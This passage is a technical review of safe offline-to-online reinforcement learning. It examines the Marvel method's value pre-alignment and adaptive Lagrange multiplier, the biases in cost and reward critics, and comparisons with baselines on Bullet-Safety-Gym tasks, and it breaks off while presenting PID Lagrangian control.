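In CarRun and AntCircle, CPQ's offline policy was over the cost limit before any online learning. In CarRun, its return was already about as high as Marvel would get it, so fine-tuning only had to lower the cost. Becoming too cautious at the start of fine-tuning would do much less damage in such a task than in BallCircle, where nearly all of the possible gain comes from using the cost allowance better.

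In three of the six tasks, Marvel's average cost is within 0.5 of the limit, as one would expect of a good solution. But with an average of 19.8 over five seeds and a limit of 20, some runs probably exceeded the limit unless results barely differed between seeds.

### Cal-QL and replayed offline data

Chen and colleagues added comparisons with two other reward-only approaches, including Cal-QL, and used the adaptive controller to set the multiplier in both. They describe Cal-QL's performance as reasonable but below Marvel's, and they consider it unsuited to the problem because it was not designed for a cost limit. They mention no change to Cal-QL other than the controller, so this comparison did not test calibrating both critics.

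The other approach put the offline data into SAC's replay buffer and trained on it together with new steps. RLPD uses the same idea when reward is the only objective. With a cost limit, the problem was overshoot rather than stagnation, because the cost ended up far above the limit.

Another baseline replaced the offline policy's critics. It trained a policy to imitate the dataset, then trained new critics to predict that policy's reward and cost, and started online learning from them. This baseline also exceeded the cost limit, even with the adaptive controller. Chen and colleagues attribute this to unsafe actions in the data, which an imitating policy copies along with the safe ones.

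### Where other methods keep up

The study's own results include exceptions to the broad claim that reward-only O2O methods do not work well under a cost limit. In CarRun, SO2 ended with a return of 522.2 and a cost of 16.2, which is 95% of Marvel's return at a slightly lower cost. SO2 corrects for unreliable reward estimates but was not designed to handle costs. Adding a cost critic and a well-behaved multiplier was apparently enough in this task.

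In BallRun, SAC-Lag trained from scratch ended slightly ahead of Marvel. With five seeds, the lead is too small to mean much, but the result shows that the offline stage brought no lasting benefit there, even with Marvel's additions. This is different from a failed transfer, because if a learner can master a task from scratch within the same training budget, a good starting policy can only help it in the early updates.

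PEX outperformed Marvel in AntCircle, but all the returns in that comparison were tiny. Marvel's was 5.6, while a different type of offline policy reached 221.6 on the same task, though with a cost of 54.7. None of the fine-tuned policies had learned to do much, so their ranking is weak evidence about transfer. The AntRun results are similarly uninformative. Marvel improved neither reward nor cost much there, which Chen and colleagues list as a limitation of the method.

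Even the warm start partly succeeded. Its final HalfCheetah policy was within the cost limit and had more than eight times the offline policy's return. But it exceeded the limit during training, and its final return was 37% below Marvel's. That result might be acceptable in a simulator, but not on a real robot.

The other type of offline policy in AntCircle was Liu and colleagues' constrained decision transformer (CDT), a sequence model that chooses actions to match a requested total reward and cost. Chen and colleagues trained it offline, then used a simple fine-tuning method with a replay buffer.

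| Task | CDT offline (return / cost) | CDT fine-tuned (return / cost) |
|---|---|---|
| BallCircle | 521.7 / 18.3 | 468.7 / 9.3 |
| BallRun | 448.5 / 48.5 | 449.0 / 50.3 |
| CarCircle | 328.7 / 18.1 | 320.2 / 23.1 |
| CarRun | 553.9 / 25.1 | 542.0 / 23.3 |
| AntCircle | 221.6 / 54.7 | 161.2 / 36.4 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,358.0 / 24.3 | 1,536.7 / 3.9 |

CDT reportedly stagnates or gets worse during fine-tuning because it has no fine-tuning procedure designed for it. In BallCircle, its return fell and its cost dropped further below the limit. In four other tasks, its cost ended above the limit. HalfCheetah was a clear exception, where its return rose and its cost fell from above the limit to 3.9. The final policy there earned almost exactly the same return as Marvel's at a fifth of the cost.

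The offline column matters more for judging Marvel. In BallCircle, CDT reached 86% of Marvel's final return within the cost limit, without any online interaction. In CarCircle it reached 96%. CDT is a larger model than the networks CPQ uses, so the comparison between them is uneven. Still, much of Marvel's large gain in BallCircle makes up for a weak offline policy. Fine-tuning a strong policy would leave less room for improvement, and a bad warm start would do more harm.

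### Weaknesses of the comparison

Chen and colleagues adapted every rival method themselves, because none had an official version for cost limits, so the near-zero scores of JSRL and PEX are hard to interpret. SAC-Lag learned useful policies from scratch in some of these tasks within the same number of updates. A new policy guided into good states should do at least as well, so returns near zero point to a problem with the adaptation or its settings as much as to a problem with the idea. The description of PEX states that the critics' value estimates decide between the two proposed actions, but not whether predicted cost counts in this choice. If it does not, the agent will pick the action with the higher estimated reward, however unsafe, and no multiplier applied later in training the policy can undo that choice.

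The description of the warm start is inconsistent. According to the main text, the adaptive controller updates the multiplier in all the baselines, which gives them an advantage over their original designs. But the appendix describes the warm start as having neither the controller nor retrained critics. A later experiment supports the appendix, because in it the warm start is a run with dual ascent and a multiplier that starts at zero. If the warm start did use the controller, the gap between it and Marvel would come from the retrained critics alone; otherwise it would come from both the critics and the controller. The discrepancy probably changes the ranking very little, since Chen and colleagues also ran the controller without retrained critics and found that it performed much like naive fine-tuning.

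Chen and colleagues also altered the standard offline data, mixing steps from a policy that acts at random into the DSRL trajectories to control the dataset's quality. This makes it risky to compare their offline scores with those in other studies, and it may have weakened CPQ's policies. However, they tested Marvel on offline policies of higher and lower quality and found that it improved both quickly.

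A single cost limit is a narrow test. Offline studies usually vary the limit, as Liu and colleagues did, and Chemingui and colleagues report their main results on Bullet tasks at a limit of 5. In BallCircle, that would allow 5 unsafe steps out of 200. A policy that explores as much as Marvel does in its first updates would exceed this limit sooner and by a larger factor, while a stagnating policy with zero cost would look relatively better.

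The training schedule is also unusual. SAC normally makes about one update per step of interaction, and SO2 was built around ten. If the figure of 600 steps per update is correct, the learners in this study had plenty of data but made very few updates. That favours a method whose critics are already accurate when online learning begins. Marvel's critics get extra training on the offline data first, and those updates do not count towards the 500. A warm start with many more updates per step might correct its critics much earlier, but it might equally overshoot sooner, and we can't predict which without running the experiment.

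Every run in the study had a cost limit, so the results can't show whether the limit caused a method's poor performance. Nakamoto and colleagues saw plain SAC lose much of an offline policy's performance when reward was the only goal, so some of the warm start's trouble in BallCircle might occur without any constraint. Measuring the limit's effect would require repeating the same runs on the same tasks without it.

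Chen and colleagues also compared their SAC-Lag with the version in a public software library. The two performed alike under the same schedule, so a faulty base learner is unlikely to explain the baselines' poor results. In BallCircle and CarRun, they also replaced CPQ with BEAR-Lag. The BEAR-Lag policies started with high costs, but Marvel still ended with the highest return within the limit in both tasks. They used the same controller settings for all ten tasks, so Marvel's results do not depend on tuning the controller for each one.

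### Results from other learners

Results with other algorithms are mixed. On simulated robot-hand tasks, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RBGA*, also found that direct fine-tuning with SAC-Lag performed worse than their own method, which keeps the offline policy as a guide.

*SaFormer* (2023) reports success at a narrower goal, which was to meet cost limits lower than the cost of any trajectory in the offline data. SaFormer is a sequence model like CDT. The researchers removed the recorded trajectories with a total cost under 3,928, then requested costs below that level. After offline training alone, the model's cost fell as the requested limit fell, but it rarely met the limit. During fine-tuning, the model targeted a cost below the limit and learned from the cautious trajectories it collected. With 200 new trajectories, it met all the limits tested. The experiment aimed to reduce cost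 rather than raise reward, so it could not have revealed stagnation. It does show that a safety-trained policy can adapt to a stricter limit with little new data.

The strongest counterexample comes from *FOSP* (Cao, Xin and colleagues, 2024), which studies robots that navigate by camera among obstacles. One of its baselines, SafeDreamer, did well with direct fine-tuning, although the paper says this often leads to an early drop in performance and to constraint violations. SafeDreamer is a safe-learning algorithm that trains partly on the predictions of a learned model of the environment. Cao and colleagues trained it offline on a mixture of safe, unsafe and random behaviour, then online for another 500,000 steps. The return rose and the cost fell on all five tasks, with the average return going from 6.7 to 12.5 and the average cost from 7.8 to 1.0.

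More practice alone does not explain the fall in cost, because DreamerV3, a related algorithm that ignores cost, went through the same two stages and ended with an average cost of 171. FOSP, the paper's own method, earned a reward of 16.6, higher than SafeDreamer's, with a cost of 0.5. FOSP includes a version of PEX that considers predicted cost when choosing between the two actions, which adds to the doubt about whether the poor PEX results in BallCircle and similar tasks are due to the method itself.

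These averages compare the start of fine-tuning with the end, so they would not reveal a temporary overshoot like the warm start's in HalfCheetah. They do show that a policy trained offline under a constraint can improve by direct fine-tuning. One difference from the BallCircle experiment is that SafeDreamer was the learner both offline and online, whereas in BallCircle SAC-Lag took over critics that CPQ had trained with a different objective.

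## Misleading estimates of reward and cost

Chen and colleagues trace the warm start's failures to two causes. First, the Lagrange multiplier has no suitable value when online learning begins. Second, offline training leaves the two critics with wrong estimates of reward and cost, and SAC-Lag then adjusts the policy to fit those estimates.

### How wrong cost estimates could hold a policy back

Offline training adds pessimism about out-of-distribution actions and online training does not, a difference that Chen and colleagues call objective mismatch. A critic that does well on the offline objective is therefore trained to give inaccurate estimates for the actions that an online learner needs to try.

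They expect the opposite error for recorded actions because nearly all recorded steps have zero cost (cost sparsity). When they plotted states from the environment in two dimensions, rewards appeared all over the plot, but costs appeared only as isolated points and small clusters. They argue that a cost critic trained on such data predicts extremely low costs for most recorded actions.

If both errors are present, recorded actions look cheaper than they are and unrecorded ones look more expensive. SAC-Lag favours actions with a high value of Q_r − λ Q_c, so the policy stays close to the data even where an unrecorded action would earn more within the limit. Suppose that the cost limit is 20, that λ is 0.1, and that the reward critic is correct about two actions:

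| Action | Reward | True cost | Predicted cost | Score with true cost | Score with predicted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, in the data | 2 | 10 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| B, not in the data | 6 | 18 | 60 | 4.2 | 0 |

Actions A and B are both within the limit. The true value is 1.0 for A and 4.2 for B, but the predicted value is 1.9 for A and 0 for B. The policy therefore moves towards A, the agent collects more steps like A, and nothing corrects the estimate for B.

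In this example, pessimism alone is enough to hold the policy back. If only the estimate for B were wrong, A would still score higher, at 1.0 to 0. Cost sparsity widens the gap but would not reverse the ranking by itself, because if only the estimate for A were wrong, B would score higher, at 4.2 to 1.9.

### Whether the cost critic has any influence

The example requires the multiplier λ to be positive. With λ = 0, B scores higher, 6 to 2, whatever the cost critic predicts. In BallCircle, the warm start's multiplier began at zero, and the offline policy's cost was 11 against a limit of 20. Dual ascent keeps λ at zero until the cost exceeds the limit, so the cost critic has no effect on the policy's objective until then. The adaptive controller would also have kept λ at or very near zero.

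Exaggerated cost estimates therefore can't have held the policy back through the Lagrangian objective while the multiplier was zero. Another experiment by Chen and colleagues counts against this explanation. A warm start with a hand-picked positive multiplier did better than one whose multiplier started at zero, though worse than Marvel. If exaggerated costs were the main obstacle, giving them weight from the first update should have made the stagnation worse.

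Errors in predicted cost could still have distorted the reward critic. CPQ trains the reward critic towards the immediate reward r alone whenever the predicted cost of the next action is above the limit. Suppose the agent would earn a reward of 3 at each of 100 remaining steps. With γ = 0.99, the correct target is about 190. If the cost critic wrongly predicts a cost of 60 for the next action, which is above the limit, the target is 3. The reward critic then severely underestimates the value of the present action, and SAC-Lag inherits this estimate whatever λ is.

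This mechanism is an inference from CPQ's update rule, and Chen and colleagues do not propose it. Its importance depends on how often the filter removed future reward during offline training. But it would explain why the warm start lost two thirds of its return in the first 100 updates while its cost fell to zero. A policy that follows a misleading reward critic may hardly move the ball, which earns little reward and keeps the ball inside the safety zone.

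An ablation, which removes parts of a method to see what each contributes, fits this reading. Marvel retrains both critics on the offline data before fine-tuning. When Chen and colleagues retrained only the reward critic in BallCircle, the final return was 364.7 and the cost was 11.2. When they retrained only the cost critic, the return was 64.1 and the cost was 5.3, similar to naive fine-tuning. The reward critic was therefore the larger obstacle in this task, although most of their argument concerns the cost critic.

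In CarRun, the offline policy's cost was 72, so the multiplier rose from the first update and the cost critic affected the policy immediately. Retraining only the reward critic sent the cost sharply above the limit. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the agent neglecting cost when its reward estimates are optimistic and its cost estimates are too high. That is hard to follow, since high cost estimates should make an agent more careful. A simpler explanation is that the cost critic, which had not been retrained, ranked actions wrongly, so even a large multiplier could not move the policy towards safer ones.

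### Why the harmful errors have opposite signs

Policy training seeks out actions that look better than they are, which means actions with overestimated reward or underestimated cost.

Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain how this biases cost estimates even when the critic's errors average out to zero. Whenever λ is positive, the policy moves towards actions with a low predicted cost. If each prediction contains random noise ε, then

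average of min_a [Q_c(s, a) + ε] ≤ min_a Q_c(s, a)

Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 10, and each prediction is equally likely to be 5 too high or 5 too low. The lower prediction is 5 three times out of four and 15 otherwise, so it averages 7.5. The critic then uses this low value in the targets for earlier states, and the error accumulates. Wu and colleagues found that SAC-Lag's cost predictions were far below the average discounted cost of 100 test episodes, and the policies often exceeded the cost limit.

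Many reinforcement learning algorithms train two reward critics and use the lower prediction in the target to counteract overestimation. Using the lower of two cost predictions would tend to underestimate cost, so Xu and colleagues applied this method only to the reward critic in CPQ.

Newer methods therefore treat reward and cost critics in opposite ways. Wu and colleagues train several cost critics and use their mean plus a multiple of their standard deviation, so disagreement among the critics raises the estimated cost. In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) train critics that predict a range of possible totals, then discard the highest reward predictions and the lowest cost predictions. They warn that early in training the cost estimates may still be too unreliable to control the cost of exploration.

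Offline methods follow the same pattern. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) also uses a mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation to judge whether a policy is safe. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) raises the predicted cost and lowers the predicted reward of unsafe and out-of-distribution actions. These corrections make the offline policy safer, but they add to the objective mismatch if an online learner inherits the critics.

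Algorithms that don't reuse old steps can also underestimate cost. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) examined two online methods, constrained policy optimization and a PID-controlled Lagrangian method. They estimated true costs from 1,000 episodes per policy and found that the critics' predictions were consistently too low in several environments. Their remedy stores unsafe states in a memory and adds a cost to states that resemble them. They also note that underestimating cost encourages exploration, while overestimating it discourages exploration and so can help in dangerous regions.

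These studies suggest that a warm start leads to overshoot, whereas Chen and colleagues argue that it leads to stagnation. The outcome may depend on the offline method. CPQ raises the predicted cost of unfamiliar actions, and its warm start in BallCircle stagnated. BEAR-Lag keeps the policy near the data without raising predicted costs. During fine-tuning from a warm start, its BallCircle return rose from 394 to 440.2 and its cost rose from 19 to 100.0, five times the limit.

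A slow multiplier can't fully explain that overshoot if the warm start used dual ascent. With a cost of 100 and the learning rate Chen and colleagues list, 500 updates would raise λ from zero to about 4, while a value of about 0.65 suits this task. The policy had probably been strongly penalized for its predicted cost for hundreds of updates without reducing its actual cost. This suggests that the cost critic gave poor directions for updating the policy.

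### Sparse costs and missing violations

If a policy rarely incurs costs, a critic is correct to predict low costs. The training target passes each cost back to the steps before it. With γ = 0.99, a certain cost of 1 ten steps ahead should add about 0.90 to the present prediction. Sparse costs lead to predictions that are too low only when this process fails or when the dataset lacks the dangerous steps.

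The DSRL data that Liu and colleagues collected contain dangerous steps because they include both reckless and cautious behaviour. But most steps can have zero cost even when many trajectories exceed the cost limit. For example, a 200-step BallCircle trajectory with 30 steps outside the safety zone has 1.5 times the permitted cost, yet 85% of its steps have zero cost.

Much sparser labels do produce the error Chen and colleagues describe. In *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026) studied data in which a supervisor stops each episode at the first violation, and only that step has a cost. In a motorway-driving simulation, a critic trained on these labels predicted high cost at the violation and almost none elsewhere, even when the car was already dangerously close to another vehicle.

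To fix this, Gelo and colleagues spread the cost over the steps that led to the violation. They train a network to predict, from the trajectory so far, whether the episode will contain a violation. The change in this prediction at each step becomes the step's new cost. If the predictions over four steps are 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 1.0, the costs are 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3. A correction at the last step makes the sum equal the original cost exactly, so the same policies as before satisfy a limit on the plain sum. In the driving task and a robot-arm task, policies trained offline on the new costs had roughly one fifth as many violations, without a statistically significant loss of reward.

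Some datasets contain no violations. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who stops a robot whenever it is about to hit an obstacle. The last recorded states are safe, but without the person's help the robot's momentum would carry it into the obstacle. The paper calls such states safe but infeasible, because a violation will follow within a few steps whatever the robot does. A cost critic cannot recognise them if every recorded cost is zero.

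Their method, PROCO, generates the missing violations in four steps.

1. It trains several networks on the dataset to predict the next state from the present state and action.
2. A large language model writes a cost function from a description of the task and the safety rule, with the instruction to mark states close to danger as unsafe too. PROCO checks the function on 100 real unsafe samples, all of which it should mark, and on the safe data, where it may mark only a set share. If the function fails, the language model receives feedback and tries again, up to a maximum number of attempts.
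3. Starting from recorded states, PROCO simulates short sequences of the policy's actions with added noise. It keeps only the sequences in which the cost function finds a violation.
4. It trains a critic on both recorded and simulated steps to predict the worst violation ahead rather than the total cost.

The critic's target in the last step is

(1 − γ) h(s) + γ max{ h(s), V_h(s′) }

where h(s) is positive for an unsafe state and zero or negative for a safe one, and V_h(s′) is the lowest value that any action can achieve from the next state. For simulated steps, PROCO takes the worst next state that its networks predict. The maximum carries a single future violation back to earlier states without adding up costs. This suits a hard constraint, unlike the average limits in most of the work above.

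Xue and colleagues removed the unsafe data from 17 Safety-Gymnasium tasks and combined PROCO with three existing offline methods. The costs below are scaled so that 1 is their safety limit, which corresponds to a total cost of 10.

| Offline method | Average reward / cost | Safe tasks | Average reward / cost with PROCO | Safe tasks with PROCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 0.50 / 10.70 | 0 of 17 | 0.14 / 0.60 | 15 of 17 |
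| CAPS | 0.38 / 4.96 | 1 of 17 | 0.11 / 0.69 | 12 of 17 |
| LSPC | 0.38 / 6.99 | 2 of 17 | 0.19 / 1.44 | 8 of 17 |

The gain in safety came with a large loss of reward. Even so, the results without PROCO show how badly offline safety methods can fail when they have no examples of danger. Another baseline, CCAC, deliberately estimates costs conservatively, but its average cost was 12.55, so pessimism about unfamiliar actions did not make up for the lack of recorded violations in this case.

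PROCO's advantage over FISOR depended on how much unsafe data was missing. Xue and colleagues restored 10%, 20%, 50% and then all of it. PROCO was much safer than FISOR when the data contained few violations, but with the full data it had a lower cost only at the expense of some reward. Longer simulated sequences also made policies less safe in the navigation tasks, where the networks predicted the next state less accurately.

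In these experiments, underestimating cost led to violations, not stagnation. On a circle task like those in Bullet-Safety-Gym, FISOR's critic failed to identify which recorded states were close to a violation, and its policy crossed the boundary to gain reward. This supports treating sparsity and pessimism as separate problems, with sparsity leading to overshoot and pessimism to stagnation. Xue and colleagues tested policies only after offline training, so their results do not show whether better cost estimates would also help fine-tuning.

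### Value pre-alignment

Marvel's retraining of the critics is called value pre-alignment (VPA). The offline policy π₀ stays frozen, and the critics start from their offline weights. For each recorded step, VPA samples a next action a′ from π₀ and moves the two critics towards these targets:

reward: r + γ [ Q_r(s′, a′) − α_r log π₀(a′|s′) ]

cost: c + γ [ Q_c(s′, a′) − α_c log π₀(a′|s′) ]

Neither target contains CPQ's penalty on unfamiliar actions or its filter on future reward. Apart from the logarithmic terms, the critics now estimate the reward and cost that the offline policy would accumulate. The logarithmic terms raise both estimates where the policy spreads its probability over many actions. Chen and colleagues set α_r to 0.001 and α_c to 0.0005 so that the reward estimates encourage exploration and the cost estimates remain more accurate.

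They also prove a bound on the remaining error. Let Q_0 be an offline critic, Q_K the same critic after K rounds of VPA, and Q^π₀ the exact solution for the offline policy. Then, with high probability,

‖Q_K − Q^π₀‖ ≤ √(C ε) / (1 − γ) + γ^K ‖Q_0 − Q^π₀‖

The double bars stand for the root-mean-square error over the states and actions that π₀ visits. The last term is the error left over from offline training, and it shrinks with every round of fitting the critic to the whole dataset. With γ = 0.99, less than 1% of it remains after 500 rounds. Each round takes far more computation than one gradient update.

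The other term does not shrink with more rounds. It contains ε, the error of each fit, which falls with more data and a more flexible network. It also contains C, which measures how well the dataset covers the offline policy's behaviour:

d^π₀(s, a) / d^μ(s, a) ≤ C for every state and action

Here d^π₀ is how often the offline policy visits a state-action pair, and d^μ is how often the data-collecting policy does. If a pair makes up 1% of the offline policy's visits but 0.1% of the data, C must be at least 10. If the offline policy takes an action that the data-collecting policy never takes, no finite C exists and the theorem does not apply.

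The bound is also looser than it appears, because the definition of ε stated with the result omits a factor of 1/(1 − γ)² that is included in the proof. With γ = 0.99, this factor makes the first term 100 times larger. The theorem gives a reason to expect improvement from VPA, but it does not guarantee accurate critics on a dataset of realistic size.

The error is also averaged over the offline policy's visits, so an action that this policy rarely takes contributes little to it, however wrong the action's estimate is. These actions matter most in fine-tuning, because the policy can improve only by changing what it does. Chen and colleagues interpret the theory as predicting better estimates for out-of-distribution actions too, but they found that in practice VPA tends to make these estimates over-optimistic. They attribute this to gaps in the data and the limits of neural networks.

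They still consider the optimism helpful because it leads the agent to try new actions. They acknowledge that this raises the risk of violations, which they leave the adaptive controller to handle.

### Rank correlations before and after

To check the critics, Chen and colleagues compared predicted values with the results of simulated episodes that followed the offline policy. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two orderings of the same n items:

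ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / [ n (n² − 1) ]

where d is the difference between an item's ranks in the two orderings. A value of 1 means identical orderings, 0 means no relation and −1 means exactly reversed orderings. With four items, swapping two neighbours gives 0.8. In the table, "data" means that the episodes started from recorded state-action pairs, and "random" means that they started from random pairs, which may be out of distribution.

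| Critic | BallCircle, data | BallCircle, random | CarRun, data | CarRun, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, before VPA | −0.39 | −0.24 | −0.51 | −0.11 |
| Reward, after VPA | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.83 | −0.01 |
| Cost, before VPA | 0.17 | −0.25 | −0.43 | −0.24 |
| Cost, after VPA | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.13 |

Before VPA, the reward critic tended to rank better pairs below worse ones, even on recorded data. This is worse than a critic that had learned nothing, which would score around zero. CPQ's filter could cause this reversal if high-reward behaviour often comes with a high predicted cost, because the filter would then remove future reward from the high-reward pairs. The numbers also fit the ablation, because in BallCircle the reward critic was further from the correct order on recorded pairs than the cost critic.

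VPA improved all eight correlations, but not equally. In CarRun, the reward critic still did not rank random pairs usefully. This may have done little harm, since the offline policy already earned almost as much reward as Marvel did and only had to reduce its cost.

However, rank correlations can't confirm the original argument that cost predictions are too low for recorded actions and too high for others. Each correlation covers only one of these groups, and it would stay the same if every prediction in the group doubled. A direct test would compare the average predicted and true costs of recorded and unrecorded actions, before and after VPA.

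The correlations also pool different states, so a critic can score well by separating better states from worse ones while still ranking the actions within each state badly. The policy update depends on the ranking of actions within a state.

### The full ablation

The ablation in BallCircle included five versions of VPA, all with the adaptive controller.

| Critics that VPA retrained | Logarithmic terms | Critics' starting point | Final return / cost |
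|---|---|---|---|
| Reward and cost | Yes | Offline critics | 603.9 / 19.8 |
| Reward and cost | No | Offline critics | 511.3 / 16.9 |
| Reward only | No | Offline critics | 364.7 / 11.2 |
| Cost only | No | Offline critics | 64.1 / 5.3 |
| Reward and cost | Yes | Random networks | 1.2 / 51.0 |

Retraining the cost critic alone left the return below that of the offline policy, but combined with a retrained reward critic it raised the return from 364.7 to 511.3. This is consistent with the cost critic having no influence until the policy approaches the cost limit. A better reward critic leads the policy to faster and riskier behaviour, the multiplier becomes positive, and errors in the cost critic then start to affect the policy. When only the reward critic was retrained, results varied widely between seeds in BallCircle, CarCircle and HalfCheetah, so the average cost of 11.2 may include runs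 well above the limit.

The logarithmic terms appear to add 92.6 to the return, which is surprising because they are so small. Chen and colleagues describe the policy's entropy, the average of −log π₀, as typically a single-digit number. With α_r = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the terms can then change a reward estimate by at most about 1, whereas the offline policy's return of 166 over 200 steps corresponds to a discounted total of about 70. A change of about 1 could still reverse the ranking of two actions with nearly equal estimates. But Chen and colleagues also found that other values of the two coefficients made little difference to final performance, and with five seeds, some of the gain could be due to chance.

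### Critics from other sources

Removing pessimism from the critics is not enough to bring the cost within the limit. Chen and colleagues started online learning with critics that had no penalty on unfamiliar actions and were trained to evaluate a policy that imitates the dataset, but the cost stayed above the limit.

The policy copied unsafe actions, but transfer may also be poor because the critics evaluated the wrong policy. A cost prediction depends on which policy acts after the first action. For these critics, that policy is an average of all the policies that contributed to the dataset, both cautious and reckless. An action that is safe when the offline policy continues may therefore look dangerous if reckless policies followed it in the data, and an unsafe action may look safe if cautious policies followed it. VPA avoids this problem by evaluating the policy that fine-tuning starts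 from.

The worst version in the ablation started VPA from random networks and had a return of 1.2 and a cost of 51.0. Chen and colleagues conclude that the offline critics, though inaccurate, contain useful knowledge. This is compatible with the reversed rankings above, because a network's output can be wrong while its inner layers already distinguish the relevant features of a state. Retraining then needs to change much less than it would in a random network.

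The result also seems to conflict with critic-free pretraining, where new critics matched or outperformed inherited ones on tasks without a cost limit. The randomly initialized network may not have had enough training here to become useful. Li and colleagues gave their new critic 10,000 updates on the offline data, which they put at 0.5% of all training steps, implying a total of about 2 million. The BallCircle run had only 500 policy updates. Chen and colleagues also limited the number of VPA steps for efficiency, and their reward critic's learning rate was 0.00003, a tenth of a common setting for SAC.

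Most of the algorithms in the critic-free study also include a term, absent from SAC-Lag, that keeps the policy close to an imitation of the data and so limits the damage a poor critic can do. And the critic-free study measured success rates, so an unsuccessful early trial wasted only time. Training new reward and cost critics in BallCircle for much longer before fine-tuning could separate these explanations. If the new critics still failed, the offline critics would have to contain something that the dataset alone does not easily provide.

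There is little independent evidence about the critics. Yu and colleagues repeat the diagnosis of mismatched value estimates, citing Chen and colleagues, but they did not compare their critics' predictions with true values or test VPA. Their direct fine-tuning baseline started from implicit Q-learning, an offline method that learns values from recorded actions and normally doesn't need to penalise unrecorded ones. They also replaced the benchmark's yes-or-no cost with a continuous one, which gives a cost critic more information. Direct fine-tuning still did worse than their guided method on the robot-hand tasks. It may therefore do worse even without CPQ-style pessimism or uninformative costs, though both may worsen its results.

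## The Lagrange multiplier that does not carry over

Even with accurate critics, SAC-Lag has to weigh reward against cost, and the Lagrange multiplier λ sets that weight. Offline training may produce no value for λ, or one that is far from what online learning needs. Chen and colleagues call this problem Lagrange multiplier mismatch.

### The price of a unit of cost

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned penalty for constraint violation, measured in units of reward. With λ = 0.65, an action that adds one unit of future cost is worth taking only if it also adds more than 0.65 units of future reward.

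The right value of λ depends on the task and on the cost limit. At the solution of the constrained problem, λ equals the extra return that one more unit of permitted cost would bring. This is the slope of the curve of highest achievable return against cost limit. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) uses this slope to measure how restrictive a limit is, and finds that it varies between tasks and between limits within one task.

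In BallCircle, Chen and colleagues found by trial that SAC-Lag needs a λ of about 0.65. Gronauer's results allow a rough check of this value. His learner lost 4% of its return when it lowered its average cost from about 80 to about 24. If its return under the limit was close to Marvel's 604, it lost about 25 units of return to reduce cost by about 55, or 0.45 units of return per unit of cost. The two studies used different learners and episode lengths, so the two values can be compared only by order of magnitude.

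The suitable multiplier also depends on the scale of the critics, so retraining them changes it. In the earlier example, action B offers 4 more units of reward than action A. The true costs differ by 8, so B scores higher as long as λ is below 4/8 = 0.5. The predicted costs differ by 59, which lowers that threshold to 4/59, or about 0.07. Terms that keep the policy close to the dataset also raise the λ needed to move it.

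### What offline training provides

CPQ has no Lagrange multiplier to carry over to online training. BEAR-Lag's multiplier was about 1,500 in BallCircle after offline training. At that value, the penalty for a single unsafe step is more than twice the return that Marvel earned in a whole episode.

Chen and colleagues don't explain why λ was so high. One likely reason is that λ rises at every update while the predicted cost exceeds the limit. If the requirement to stay near the data prevents the policy from lowering that cost, λ keeps growing. With a step size of 0.001, a predicted excess of 15 at each of 100,000 updates would be enough to raise λ to 1,500. A λ reached this way reflects how long the conflict lasted and has little to do with how much reward a unit of cost is worth.

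It might seem possible to calculate a suitable λ from the offline policy itself. However, *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that for a fixed policy with average cost c and limit d, the multiplier's part of the objective is

λ (d − c)

which is a straight line in λ. If the cost is below the limit, the minimum is at λ = 0. If the cost is above the limit, the minimum is at the highest value that λ may take. If the two are equal, every λ is equally good. CPQ's policy in BallCircle had a cost of 11, so this calculation gives zero. In CarRun its cost was 72, so the calculation gives the maximum. The values that worked in practice were 0.65 and 0.5.

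These values suit the better policies the learner reaches later, when its cost is near the limit. In BallCircle, a multiplier of zero is therefore reasonable at the start of fine-tuning and becomes a problem only once the policy's cost reaches the limit.

### How long dual ascent takes

Each dual ascent update changes λ by the step size times the difference between cost and limit. The table shows roughly how many updates λ needs to reach 0.65 if that difference stays constant.

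| Starting λ | Cost | Updates with step size 0.001 | Updates with step size 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 over the limit | 11 | 108 |
| 0 | 5 over the limit | 130 | 1,300 |
| 1,500 | 20 under the limit | 75,000 | 750,000 |

Chen and colleagues list a step size of 0.0001, and their BallCircle runs had 500 policy updates. With one multiplier update per policy update, λ would not reach 0.65 within the run if the cost were only slightly too high. If λ started at 1,500, it would not come close to 0.65, even at the fastest possible descent, which the table assumes. With a limit of 20, the cost can be at most 20 below the limit but up to 180 above it in a 200-step episode, so λ can rise nine times as fast as it can fall.

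Raising λ from zero is no safer when violations are small, because it takes the same total excess. With a step size of 0.001, the excesses at each update must add up to 650 before λ reaches 0.65, whether this takes 11 updates or 130. The agent ran three episodes per update, so that comes to about 1,950 unsafe steps beyond the allowance. With a step size of 0.0001, it would be 19,500.

A larger step size reduces this total, but *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), which introduced the benchmark of that name, warns that a large step size for the multiplier causes excessive oscillation, while a small one slows convergence. It adds that a low initial multiplier value delays the search for safe policies.

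Yu and colleagues started their SAC-Lag runs with λ = 0.001 and kept it between 0 and 5, which rules out anything like 1,500. They used a learning rate of 0.001 with Adam, an optimiser that divides each step by the recent size of the gradients. λ therefore moves by roughly 0.001 per update whether the cost is 5 or 60 over the limit, and would take about 650 updates to reach 0.65.

### PID control

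The standard remedy for slow or oscillating multipliers comes from *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020). It treats constrained learning as a control problem in which the multiplier is the control input and the cost limit is the target. Dual ascent is then integral control, which responds only to the accumulated error. Its typical fault is that the cost and the multiplier oscillate a quarter of a cycle apart.

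Their controller adds a proportional and a derivative term. At each update it measures the average episode cost C and calculates

Δ = C − d

I = max(0, I_old + Δ)

D = max(0, C − C_old)

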